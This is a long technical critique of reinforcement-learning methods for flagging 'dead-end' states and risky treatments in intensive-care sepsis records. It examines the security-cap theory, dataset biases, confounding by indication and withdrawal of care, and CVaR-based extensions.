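Fatemi and colleagues argue that learning which treatments to avoid is an exponentially smaller problem than learning which treatment is best. They base this on Proposition 1, which requires exact values only for dead-ends. A dead-end leads only to other dead-ends or to failure, so its value doesn't depend on the values of any other states. The agent can therefore ignore everything that might follow from the other treatments. With 25 treatments and 18 decisions, there are about 10²⁵ possible treatment sequences, and this number grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

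The paper's appendix makes this claim, at least for a table whose values all start at −1. The main text gives no such condition and describes finding Q_D or Q_R as the exponentially smaller problem. Microsoft goes further in its account, saying the method "provably requires exponentially less data than the standard methods". The paper contains no theorem about the amount of data, and its hospital experiments use neural networks rather than such a table.

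Even where its condition holds, the argument does not account for the data needed to raise the values of safe actions. A table that starts at −1 is secure before the agent has seen any data, so all the data serve this purpose. A value can rise only when the agent reaches success or a state whose value has already risen.

Learning to cross the bridge of 25 cells with the secure random walk is extremely slow. The walk chooses uniformly when every action has a value of −1, so its first crossing takes about 34 million attempts on average. That crossing raises only the value of "forward" in the last cell. The value of "forward" in the second-to-last cell can rise only once the agent reaches the last cell again, which takes another 17 million attempts. Raising the value of "forward" in every cell takes about 67 million attempts in total. A value table that starts at 0 needs only a few hundred falls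 to make crossings routine, but it doesn't meet the conditions of the security result.

The comparison with 10²⁵ sequences is also misleading because ordinary Q-learning doesn't evaluate every sequence either. It stores one value for each pair of state and action, so 100 states with 25 treatments need 2,500 values, however long the sequence of decisions is. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* lists R-Max and a modified form of Q-learning among the algorithms with polynomial guarantees for learning a near-optimal policy in discounted tasks.

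If each state recorded the patient's whole history, the number of sequences would matter because the number of states would grow exponentially. But histories branch just as quickly inside a dead-end. If 17 decisions remain, there are 25¹⁷ possible treatment sequences, and a value table initialised above −1 has to learn that all of them fail. Showing that a state is not a dead-end is much easier, because one patient who survives from that state is enough.

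A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. If the records show that a treatment nearly always ends badly, doctors may have good reason to avoid it without knowing which of the other 24 is best. Deciding whether to avoid a treatment is a smaller question than finding the best one, though nobody has shown that it is exponentially smaller.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from hospital records can't try treatments itself. Suppose that in some condition doctors have used only three of the 25 treatments, and every patient died. The other 22 treatments keep the value they started with in the table. If that value was 0, the state looks perfectly safe, but if it was −1, the state looks like a dead-end, and the records can't show which is right.

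A neural network estimates the value of an untried treatment by extrapolating from similar patients and treatments. If it gives one such treatment a value of −0.2 and all others lower values, the update uses that maximum as the value of the state, and later updates carry it back to earlier states. An exploring agent would eventually try the treatment and correct the error, but this agent learns only from recorded data and cannot try it.

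To limit the damage from extrapolation, Fatemi and colleagues flag a patient's state using the median value of the 25 treatments instead of the maximum. One extreme extrapolated value can't move the median far. However, the median no longer tests for a dead-end. If 13 treatments are certain to be fatal and 12 are perfectly safe, the median is −1 even though the state is not a dead-end. The change affects only the flags, since training still uses the value of the apparently best next treatment. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation probably still occurs.

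They suggest replacing their learning algorithm with a newer one designed for fixed datasets. One common approach is to keep the agent close to the recorded actions. If the maximum were taken only over treatments that doctors had tried in similar patients, −Q_D would be the smallest risk among those treatments. A state value of −1 would then mean that no treatment tried so far had worked from that state, which is a weaker claim than that no treatment can work.

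Deaths are also scarce in the records. The training set contains 1,509 patients who died and 14,179 who survived, and each death supplies only one step with a reward of −1. Fatemi and colleagues therefore train on batches of 62 ordinary steps plus two extra steps that end in death. If every record covered the full 72 hours in four-hour steps, each fatal step would appear in training about seven times as often as any other step.

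Oversampling deaths helps the network learn from a rare signal, but it also distorts the probabilities. Suppose a treatment leads to immediate death in 10% of cases. If training samples those cases seven times as often, the apparent risk is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%. Giving each fatal step one-seventh of the weight in the update would remove this bias. Without this correction, the learned values may still rank patients usefully, but we can't read them as probabilities of death.

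### Safety from prior knowledge

An agent that must be safe from its first step needs information that doesn't come from its own failures. Moldovan and Abbeel supply this information as a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might work. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever somebody stops it, the agent can still return to its starting point with probability at least δ. This condition protects against both damage and getting trapped.

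Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. A program can efficiently check a stricter condition instead. In one grid world, a move east had an 80% chance of leaving a way back, but the method using this condition overestimated the risk by a factor of two and allowed the move only for δ of 0.6 or less.

One test of the method used a simulated Mars rover that could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. The rover could easily enter a crater but could not leave it, and entering produced no failure signal. It had satellite measurements of the terrain and could measure nearby heights before moving, so it could recognise a trap without falling into one. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) by 7,680 with δ = 0.98 and by 35,975 with δ = 0.7. Without the safety condition,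 it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty by only 3,214.

The guarantee depends on the prior. If the belief gives too little probability to steep ground, the rover may consider a crater safe.

In Analogous Safe-state Exploration, the algorithm in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, the agent starts with a set of actions known to be safe and knows which actions are immediately dangerous. It also has a measure of how similar any two actions are, and a lower bound τ on the probability of any possible transition. It doesn't need a prior over the environment's rules. Suppose a tightrope walker has to cross between two towers and has a similar rope near the ground. She practises on the low rope until she has established that she can cross the high one and return safely.

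The bound τ matters because the agent must know every state an action could lead to before it takes the action. To see any particular outcome with 95% confidence, the agent needs 29 tries of a similar safe action if τ = 0.1, and 2,995 if τ = 0.001. The real algorithm needs much higher confidence, because its guarantee covers the whole of training. Knowing a bound of this kind also gets round the result of Yang and colleagues.

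In a grid world and a platform game, the algorithm never reached an unsafe state. Three methods that also used the similarities but lacked the safety guarantee reached between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states on average.

An agent without such knowledge can get its failures from a simulator, where they do no harm. Ju, Peters and Arenz, for example, trained their walking robot's critic on simulated runs. A designer can also make rare faults more common. If a fault has a probability of 0.001, raising it to 0.1 in the simulator cuts the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it from 2,995 to 29. To recover the real risk, the program counts each run with the fault as 0.01 of a run and each run without it as 1.11 runs. This works only if the designer has thought to include the fault and knows its real probability.

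## What did the method find in intensive-care records?

Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on hospital records of patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Treatments for sepsis can also do harm. For example, according to MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, too much intravenous fluid in the early hours of severe sepsis can raise the risk of death.

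The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers selected 19,611 adults with presumed sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Each record covers up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, from 24 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis to 48 hours after. Every step contains 44 measurements and one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

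One set of measurements doesn't show how the patient's condition developed, so the first of three neural networks builds the patient's state from the history. It processes the measurements and the previous treatment step by step and compresses them into 64 numbers. The researchers trained it to predict the next measurements from these numbers and the current treatment. The other two networks use the 64 numbers to estimate a value for each of the 25 treatments. One learned Q_D and the other Q_R, both with Double DQN. The researchers held out 20% of the patients for testing, 2,660 who survived and 282 who died.

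### How many patients did the flags catch?

A treatment gets a red flag if its Q_D is at or below −0.25 and its Q_R is at or below 0.75. For a yellow flag, the thresholds are −0.15 and 0.85. A patient's state gets a flag if the median Q_D and median Q_R of the 25 treatments meet the same thresholds. The table shows how often red flags appeared.

| Hours before the end of the record | Treatments, patients who died | Treatments, survivors | States, patients who died | States, survivors |
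|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The study had two main results. At 24 hours before death, over 12% of the treatments given to patients who died had a red flag, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours before death, 2.7% of the patients who died were in a red-flagged state, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

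Red flags were much more common among patients who died, but they missed most deaths. Four hours before the end of their records, 22% of these patients had a red flag, another 17.6% had a yellow one, and about 60% had no flag.

The early warnings also involve very few people. Each percentage covers only patients whose records go back far enough. The published figures for 48 hours fit a group of 185 patients who died, so the 2.7% with a red flag is five people. The 0.2% of survivors with a red flag could be as many as six people, because that group is much larger. The evidence is better at 24 hours, where the figures fit a group of 246 patients who died. Of these, 26 had a red flag, compared with at most three survivors.

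The researchers used histograms of the learned values to choose the thresholds that best separated survivors from patients who died. The histograms came from the test patients. They also measured the error rates on these patients, so the rates would probably be somewhat higher for new patients.

### Is a flagged patient in a dead-end?

The abstract of the 2021 paper says that the results "discover that dead-ends exist in real clinical data". But every treatment in a dead-end has an exact value of −1, whereas a red flag requires only a median value of −0.25. Taken literally, a value of −0.25 means that a patient who gets the median treatment, followed by the best possible care, has a 75% chance of survival.

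The learned values contain errors, so taking them literally may be wrong. Because of overestimation, a patient with a learned value of −0.25 may have a much lower true value. Fatemi and colleagues point out that overestimation leads to fewer false alarms and more missed cases.

The extra deaths in each training batch have the opposite effect. Each fatal step is sampled about seven times as often as any other step, so a 4.5% risk of immediate death looks like 25%, which is enough for a red flag. The study doesn't measure which error is larger, so a value of −0.25 can't be converted into a probability of death.

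The rescue network (Q_R) can't resolve the question. Q_R∗ equals 1 + Q_D∗ here, and the Q_R thresholds are the Q_D thresholds plus 1, so the two exact functions would flag the same cases. But of the 246 treatments given 24 hours before death, the trained Q_D network flagged 40 and the trained Q_R network flagged 41, with only 30 in common. At least one network must have been wrong in each of the 21 cases that only one of them flagged.

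Requiring both networks to agree reduced false alarms. For treatments given to survivors 24 hours before the end, the false-alarm rate was 1.1% with the first network alone, 1.2% with the second alone and 0.6% with both. The second network therefore helps to catch random errors, but not errors that both networks share.

The duration of the flags is another test. A patient can't leave a dead-end, so a correct flag would stay on until death. Among patients who died, 32.6% had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors, so a long-lasting flag is a strong sign of danger. But only 13.9% of those who died had a red flag throughout their last eight hours. Unless the two percentages come from different groups of patients, more than half of the long-lasting flags turned off before death. Either those patients were not in a dead-end, or the flag turned off when it should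 have stayed on.

Fatemi and colleagues warn against interpreting even a red flag as a mathematical dead-end "with full precision". The results support the weaker conclusion that the learned values identify some patients at high risk of death. They don't rule out that some treatment could have saved those patients.

### Did the flagged treatments do harm?

The 2021 paper's introduction says that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, and MIT News calls about 12% of the treatments "detrimental". A red flag alone can't show that a treatment did harm, because that requires comparing it with the alternatives. For example, if all 25 treatments have a value of −0.3, each gets a red flag, even though the choice between them makes no difference.

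The researchers made such a comparison for 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, all with records from at least 24 hours before their first flag to at least 16 hours after it. Around the first flag, the treatments doctors gave had clearly lower values than the fifth-best of the 25 treatment options. The researchers concluded that better treatments were available, even for patients who eventually recovered.

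However, a gap like this can appear even when every treatment is equally good. The fifth-highest of 25 noisy estimates, like the highest, tends to be too high. With independent errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, it is too high by about 0.06 on average.

The errors are also likely to be larger for treatments that doctors rarely use. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a related criticism that Jeter and colleagues made of Q-learning for sepsis in 2019. In severely ill patients, the most common treatments have consistently low rewards because many of these patients die. A rare treatment can have a high estimated value based on a handful of cases, so the program may recommend a dangerous one. The same problem could make a rare treatment look like a safer alternative in the dead-end study.

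A larger difficulty is that doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients. This is called confounding by indication, and it can make a treatment look harmful when it has no effect. Suppose the records don't distinguish 50 mildly ill patients from 50 severely ill ones, and 10% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe cases die whatever dose they get. Doctors give a high dose to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

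| Dose | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths | Learned Q_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 40 | 1 + 20 = 21 | −0.42 |
| Low | 40 | 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | −0.18 |

Both doses have an exact value of −0.3, because 30 of the 100 patients die and the dose makes no difference. But Q-learning gives the high dose a red-flag value and the low dose a yellow-flag value. The rescue network would learn 0.58 and 0.82 from the same patients, so it would confirm both flags. The Q-learning update passes the higher value, −0.18, back to earlier states, so those states look safer than they are. More data wouldn't help, because the same pattern would appear in a million patients.

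Measurements such as blood pressure partly distinguish mild cases from severe ones, which reduces the problem. The rest of the problem comes from anything the doctors knew that isn't in the 44 measurements.

Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and patients who died had very similar learned values and SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure, before the first flag. They write that this rejects the argument that the two groups were inherently different. The similar SOFA scores are evidence against a large difference in what SOFA measures, but similar averages don't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The way the researchers selected the patients also makes the learned values look similar, because nobody in either group could have had a flag before their first one. They list the "causal entanglement" of outcomes and treatments as a subject for further work.

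The problem also arises outside sepsis. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which examines reinforcement learning on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, argues that the reward can be confounded if it reflects how ill the patients were instead of what the treatment did. The paper tests for this by removing the part of the outcome that the patients' prognosis predicts. A similar check on Q_D could show whether the differences between treatments remain after accounting for the patients' initial condition.

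### How early is the warning?

The learned values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag. After the flag, they recovered slightly in both the survivors and the patients who died. They then kept improving in the survivors but fell sharply in the patients who died. Taylor Killian, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the model was "almost eight hours ahead of a doctor's recognition of a patient's deterioration".

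The study's graphs make this hard to accept. According to their caption, the turn "precisely corresponds to a drastic increase" in vasopressors and intravenous fluids. So the doctors seem to have been responding already when the values turned, one or two steps before the flag. The state network also takes the previous treatment as input, so a sudden increase in the dose can itself lower the patient's value, in which case the flag partly reflects the doctors' own concern.

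The alignment of the records also explains some of the pattern. If we line up any set of fluctuating values at the moment each one first falls below a threshold, the average drops there. It then tends to recover partly, because some of the values crossed the threshold through a brief error. Alignment doesn't explain why the two groups later moved so far apart, so that separation is better evidence that the values track something real.

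To measure the lead time properly, researchers would have to compare when each flag appeared with when staff first noticed the deterioration. The published nursing notes allow this comparison for one patient who died. The patient's value fell sharply between the fifth and sixth steps, before the presumed onset of sepsis at the seventh. But staff had already put the patient on a breathing tube at the fourth step, and by the sixth they were asking whether to move to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than prolong life.

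### What counts as death?

In this study, Fatemi and colleagues place the −1 reward at the last recorded point when death is imminent, which may be hours or days before the patient dies. Their definition includes cases where staff disconnect life support or a patient asks for treatment to stop. "24 hours before death" therefore means 24 hours before the end of the record.

In the intensive-care study, a patient counts as having died only if death came within 48 hours of the last observation. A patient who died a week later counts as a survivor, with a reward of 0. This works like a time limit that treats a timeout as survival, so it can hide a slow dead-end. Some of the false alarms may have been patients who died later.

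Withdrawal of care causes a different error. If doctors and families always stop treatment in a certain condition, every such patient in the records dies, and the condition looks like a dead-end even if continued treatment would have saved some of them. The researchers describe three patients in detail, and the notes for all three mention comfort care. The researchers say that these notes confirm the existence of dead-ends. The notes show that staff and families expected the patients to die, which is good evidence that they were very ill, but they don't show what continued treatment would have achieved.

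Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call this the "palliative confounder". They cite findings that the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranges from 0% to 84%. Guidelines recommend more vasopressor as shock worsens, but when life support is withdrawn, the records show less vasopressor as shock worsens. The records don't label which patients were receiving comfort care.

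To test for its effects, they trained two models on MIMIC-III, then raised the lactate level in the test records and kept everything else the same. High lactate is a sign of severe illness and should prompt stronger treatment. One model, which had learned to imitate doctors' doses and was given the previous ones, reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels. The other, which wasn't given previous doses, increased treatment by about 10%. The first model scored better on standard measures, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 in predicting the doctors' doses, against 0.0742 for the second.

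The models also differed in how they learned, so the test doesn't prove that using past doses as input caused the failure. The link to withdrawal is also an inference, because comfort care wasn't labelled. But the test is relevant to the dead-end study, whose state network also takes the previous treatment as input. Researchers could run the same test on Q_D by raising the lactate level and checking whether the values fall as they should.

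### Other patients and other time steps

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to 7,792 patients with septic shock, a more severe condition in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Nearly a quarter of them died in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-IV, which covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2019 and so overlaps the original database by several years.

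They adjusted the thresholds to −0.16 and 0.84 using their test patients. At 24 hours before death, this pair flagged 8.3% of the treatments given to patients who died, with 0.7% false alarms. At four hours, the figures were 29.7% and 2.1%. The pair is much looser than the original red threshold, yet it flagged a smaller share of treatments at 24 hours. A threshold chosen for one set of patients and networks therefore can't simply be reused for another.

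This study also gives direct evidence of the pattern behind confounding by indication. Patients who died had received higher doses of both fluids and vasopressors, which Yang and colleagues attribute to their more complex conditions. They also describe one patient who got a high dose of vasopressor to support falling blood pressure, then deteriorated rapidly as the risk estimate crossed the threshold. They present the case as a sign that the method works, but a patient whose blood pressure was already falling might have deteriorated in the same way without the drug.

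In a third test, on 6,188 MIMIC-IV patients, Killian and colleagues found that the original method was only moderately good at separating survivors from patients who died, with a score of 0.66 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three tests used patients from the same hospital, so they don't show whether the method would work where doctors treat sepsis differently.

The four-hour steps are another weak point. Blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours, and an average over the step may hide the drop. Averaging can also mix up cause and effect. If a nurse starts a vasopressor in the first hour, the step's average blood pressure already includes the drug's effect, but the model treats that average as the condition that led to the treatment.

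Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that 10 of 13 earlier studies, including the dead-end study, used only four-hour steps. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III patients, and paired each state with the treatment in the following period so that the measurements came before the treatment. Treatment policies with one- or two-hour steps had the best and most stable results overall, though the pattern varied with the learning method. Sun and Tang rewarded survival and discounted future rewards during training, so the result may not apply to Q_D.

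A more radical solution is to drop fixed time steps. In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022), Fatemi, Wu and colleagues let each treatment last until the next observation. If that takes k time units, the update multiplies the value of the next state by γᵏ instead of γ. They tested this on records of 28,444 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, whose clinic visits were 23 days apart on average. When they instead filled the gaps between visits with artificial daily data, the program learned mostly to leave the dose unchanged, because the dose stayed the same in nearly every artificial step.

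They didn't apply the approach to dead-ends, but doing so would be simple. With γ = 1, γᵏ is also 1, and Q_D has no rewards to add up before the end, so the ordinary update already works for treatments of any length. The state would still have to include whatever matters about timing, such as the time since the last measurement.

The warfarin study also supports replacing Double DQN. The version based on Double DQN overestimated values by nearly ten times as much as a version restricted to treatments doctors were reasonably likely to choose.

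### Could it help doctors?

In Microsoft's account of the work, the researchers note that sepsis kills more than 200,000 people a year in US hospitals, and suggest that reducing the death rate could save "possibly tens of thousands". The flags on patients' states can't support an estimate like this, because no treatment can save a patient whose state is correctly flagged as a dead-end. Any lives saved would have to come from warnings before the dead-end or from avoiding treatments that lead into one, and the confounding leaves the benefit of avoiding a treatment uncertain.

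A false dead-end warning could also do harm. If doctors took a red flag to mean treatment was pointless, they might stop treating a patient who could have recovered. If the patient then died, the death would enter the records as further evidence of a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues say the method is meant to alert doctors to risks they may have missed, and that nobody should use it on its own to exclude patients from treatment.

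They also acknowledge that they didn't test the method on another hospital's data, ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against, or examine how its results depend on patients' demographics. The later sepsis studies by Yang and colleagues and by Killian and colleagues also relied on past records. Microsoft says that the system is for research only and that its effects on doctors' decisions and patients have not been studied.

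## Does modelling the full distribution of outcomes give better warnings?

The red flags in the 2021 sepsis study missed most of the patients who died. In 2023, Killian and colleagues proposed a more cautious version of the method. They argued that an average return can hide a treatment's worst outcomes, so a network should learn the whole distribution of returns, and warnings should depend on the worst returns in it.

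Killian and colleagues keep the two auxiliary problems and γ = 1, but each network produces samples of the return for a given state and action. The program draws 1,000 samples, sorts them and averages the lowest fraction, α. With α = 0.35, it averages the lowest 350. This average is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. With a small α, the average includes only the worst outcomes, while α = 1 gives the ordinary mean. The program then compares the CVaR with a threshold, as the original method did with Q_D. They also add a penalty during training that lowers the values of treatments absent from the records.

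They argue that the security cap still holds. The average of the lowest returns can't be above the average of all of them, so

−CVaR ≥ −Q_D ≥ P_D + F_D,

and any policy with π(s, a) ≤ 1 + CVaR satisfies the security condition. This is correct for exact values. They add that parallel results follow for the rescue function, but the condition for good actions doesn't carry over. It sets a minimum probability for each action, and a lower value makes that minimum too small. If an action succeeds immediately with probability 0.8, the condition requires a probability of at least 0.8. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the outcomes are all failures, so the CVaR of the rescue return is 0 and sets no minimum at all.

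### Only two outcomes are possible

With exact values, the return for Q_D is −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Suppose p = 0.05 and α = 0.1. Out of 1,000 episodes, 50 fail, so the lowest 100 returns consist of 50 failures and 50 successes, and their average is −0.5. If 100 or more episodes fail, the lowest 100 returns are all −1. In general,

CVaR = −min(1, p/α).

The CVaR is therefore the same probability on a different scale.

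| Failure probability, p | Q_D | CVaR with α = 0.1 | Cap from CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A threshold of −0.5 on this CVaR is the same as a threshold of −0.05 on Q_D. Killian and colleagues present α and the threshold as two settings that a hospital can tune, but with exact values both simply change the level of risk that triggers a flag. For example, a threshold of −0.1 with α = 0.5 also flags everything with a risk of at least 0.05.

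The new scale also loses information, because an action that fails one time in ten has the same CVaR as one that always fails. A state where every value is −1 therefore might not be a dead-end. In the earlier three-action example, with risks of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, all three caps would be 0 and no policy could satisfy them.

Other measures of risk can't add information either. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) calls a measure "law-invariant" if it depends only on the probability distribution of the return, and shows that CVaR and several alternatives are law-invariant. Here p determines the entire distribution, so every law-invariant measure is a function of p. Some are worse than the mean. For example, the mean minus twice the variance is −1.12 for an action with p = 0.8, which makes the action look more dangerous than certain failure, which scores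 −1.

A trained network can also produce samples between −1 and 0, although no episode has such a return. Their spread comes from the network's approximation, and the CVaR is lower where the spread is wider. The added caution might be useful, but it would reflect the network's errors rather than what could happen to the patient. Any improvement in the warnings has to come from better estimates or a stricter threshold.

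### The conservative penalty

The penalty comes from *conservative Q-learning*, a method for learning from fixed datasets. For each recorded state s and action a, its standard form adds

β · ( log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) )

to the training error, where the sum runs over all actions a′ and β sets the strength. Reducing the first term pushes every action's value down, the highest ones most. Reducing the second pushes the recorded action's value up.

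The penalty's net effect on a treatment's value depends on how often doctors gave that treatment. If 25 treatments have similar values, each receives about 4% of the downward push. The penalty therefore lowers the values of treatments that doctors gave to fewer than about 4% of similar patients, and raises the values of those they gave more often. This counters the original networks' tendency to overvalue untried treatments. But the penalty can also make a common treatment look safer than it is, so it doesn't guarantee that every value is low enough for the cap.

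Too strong a penalty makes the warnings worse. Killian and colleagues chose β = 0.035 by tuning. When they raised it to 0.1 or more, the method beat the original only for some values of α, and above 0.2 it did worse than the original for every α. Lower value estimates may keep a cap valid, but they don't help to tell patients apart if the estimates for safe and dangerous states fall together.

### Earlier alarms in LifeGate

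In LifeGate, Killian and colleagues trained both methods on a million random moves. They then collected 10,000 runs from two deliberately bad policies, which head through the dead-end area. The new method raised its alarm three steps earlier on average.

The two methods had different thresholds, however. The original used −0.15 on Q_D, and the new one used −0.5 on the CVaR with α = 0.1, which is −0.05 on the scale of Q_D. We can estimate the effect of this difference in the open corridor from earlier, where the dead-end area lies to the right and the safest policy always chooses "left". The flags depend on the median action, whose risk d cells from the area is 1.2 × (2/3)^d, or 0.158 at five cells, 0.070 at seven and 0.047 at eight. With exact values, the original method would first give a warning at five cells and the new one at seven. An agent walking to the right would get the new warning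 two steps earlier, so the stricter threshold alone could explain most of the lead.

Estimation errors also played a part. Killian and colleagues report that the original method raised its alarm only once the agent was well inside the dead-end area. With exact values, the alarm would have come several cells earlier, so the method's network must have greatly underestimated the danger. The new networks apparently did better, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them and how much from the threshold.

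### Earlier alarms in intensive care

The hospital test used 6,188 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died. The records had hourly steps instead of the four-hour steps used in 2021. The new method raised its first flag 10 hours earlier than the original on average, and about 20 hours earlier for some values of α.

The thresholds again differed, at −0.15 for the original and −0.5 for the new method. The lead was about as long for survivors as for patients who died, so the false alarms also came earlier, and they were much more common. The table shows the share of each group that was ever flagged, among 167 test patients who died and about 1,070 who survived. The last column follows from these shares.

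| Method | Flagged among patients who died | Flagged among survivors | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| New, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| New, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| New, α = 0.25 | 86% | 51% | 21% |
| New, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| New, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

With α = 0.1, the method flags nearly all the patients who die, but also 70% of the survivors. A flagged patient then has a 17% chance of dying, compared with 13.5% for all patients in the test, so a doctor learns very little from the flag. Staff would have to check five false alarms for every true one, and they might soon stop paying attention. Killian and colleagues leave the choice of α to clinicians, who can weigh missed deaths against false alarms. But a method can give earlier warnings just by flagging more patients, so a lead of 10 hours is evidence of a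 better method only if the false-alarm rates are similar.

The row for α = 1 is more informative, because the CVaR is then the mean. A mean of −0.5 should be much harder to reach than one of −0.15, yet the new networks flagged more patients in both groups. They must therefore assign much lower values than the original ones. If these values were accurate, at least half of the flagged patients would die after the median treatment, even with the best care afterwards, but only 36% of them died. Doctors may have chosen better treatments than the median one, but the values may also be too low. As in 2021, the training batches contained extra deaths, which makes treatments look more dangerous.

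### Which change made the difference?

A fairer comparison uses the *ROC curve*, which plots the share of deaths flagged against the share of survivors flagged as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died looks more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The area depends only on how the method ranks patients, so a stricter threshold can't raise it. Replacing exact values of Q_D with their CVaR can't raise it either, because this preserves the ranking for risks below α and creates ties above it. A larger area is therefore evidence of better estimates. Killian and colleagues measured the area with each change separately and with both together.

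| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks, mean only | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Networks that learn the distribution | 0.774 | 0.791 |

Either change alone, adding the penalty or learning the distribution, provides most of the improvement. Once the penalty is in place, learning the distribution adds only about 0.02. The two changes may largely correct the same fault, plausibly excessive optimism about rarely tried treatments. A hospital could get most of the benefit by adding the penalty to the original networks.

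According to the abstract, the new method increases detection by 20%. This figure seems to refer to the ratio of 0.791 to 0.663, which is 1.19. It doesn't mean the method detects 20% more deaths.

The differences among the three improved versions are too small to rank them with confidence. With 167 deaths, a standard formula gives each area a standard error of about 0.02, although comparisons on the same patients are somewhat more precise. Killian and colleagues also describe the figures for the distributional networks as averages over α in one place and as maxima in others. If they are maxima, the comparison favours the distributional networks, because their figures are the best from 50 settings of α and the mean-only networks had only one setting.

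The improvement over the original is better supported, because it persisted when the researchers trained both methods on less data. With a tenth of the training data, the full new method scored 0.685 and the original 0.535. However, the new method scored only 0.702 with three-quarters of the data and 0.791 with all of it. The last quarter is unlikely to have helped so much more than the rest. The settings may have suited the full dataset especially well, or the scores may vary widely between training runs.

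### Why learning a distribution can improve the mean

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why distributional methods often perform better even when the agent uses only the mean. They gave an ordinary learner and a distributional one the same experience. They proved that common versions of the two learn identical means when the estimates are stored in tables or are linear in fixed features. The two also performed identically in a 144-cell grid world, as predicted.

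With neural networks, one distributional method generally learned faster than the ordinary one on two standard control tasks, while another did worse. Lyle and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the networks' earlier layers. A distributional network can therefore improve Q_D even if its distribution contains no information beyond p.

Another explanation is statistical. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes proofs that fitting the distribution gives error bounds that shrink with the variance of the returns. For Q_D the variance is p(1 − p), which is small when failure is rare or nearly certain. A network needs only a single output for p to get this advantage, provided it is trained to maximise the likelihood of the outcomes, because p determines the whole distribution.

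### Later critics

A distribution can carry more information than its mean when more than two returns are possible. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains one critic to predict the distribution of a discounted safety return, which gives both the mean and the bad tail. The discounted mean depends on both the probability of failure, p, and how long the failure takes to arrive, so it doesn't determine p. A designer who needs a discount for stable learning could in principle recover p from the distribution, because only episodes without a failure have a return of exactly 0, though the return from a distant failure would be hard to distinguish from 0.

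Modelling the distribution also helps when danger is measured by degree. The critic in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) predicts a value related to the distance from unsafe states, and the agent uses the distribution of that value to judge the risk before it acts. Two actions can have the same average distance but very different worst cases. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) added CVaR to a distributional critic of accumulated costs. In simulation, the robot reached its goal more often and had fewer collisions than it did with methods that ignored risk.

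Estimates of the tail are more sensitive to error than estimates of the mean. For Q_D with α = 0.1, an error of 0.02 in p becomes an error of 0.2 in the CVaR, as long as p stays below α. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves a general bound in which the error of the learned distribution is multiplied by 1/√α, which is 10 for α = 0.01. Yoo and Woo, in *Model Risk-sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that small errors in estimated returns can badly distort estimates of risk, especially when an agent learns from a fixed dataset and then meets different situations.

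CVaR also can't reveal a danger that the network has missed completely. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains that CVaR only gives more weight to events that already have some probability. If the records contain no failures after a treatment and the network estimates p = 0, the CVaR is 0 for every α.

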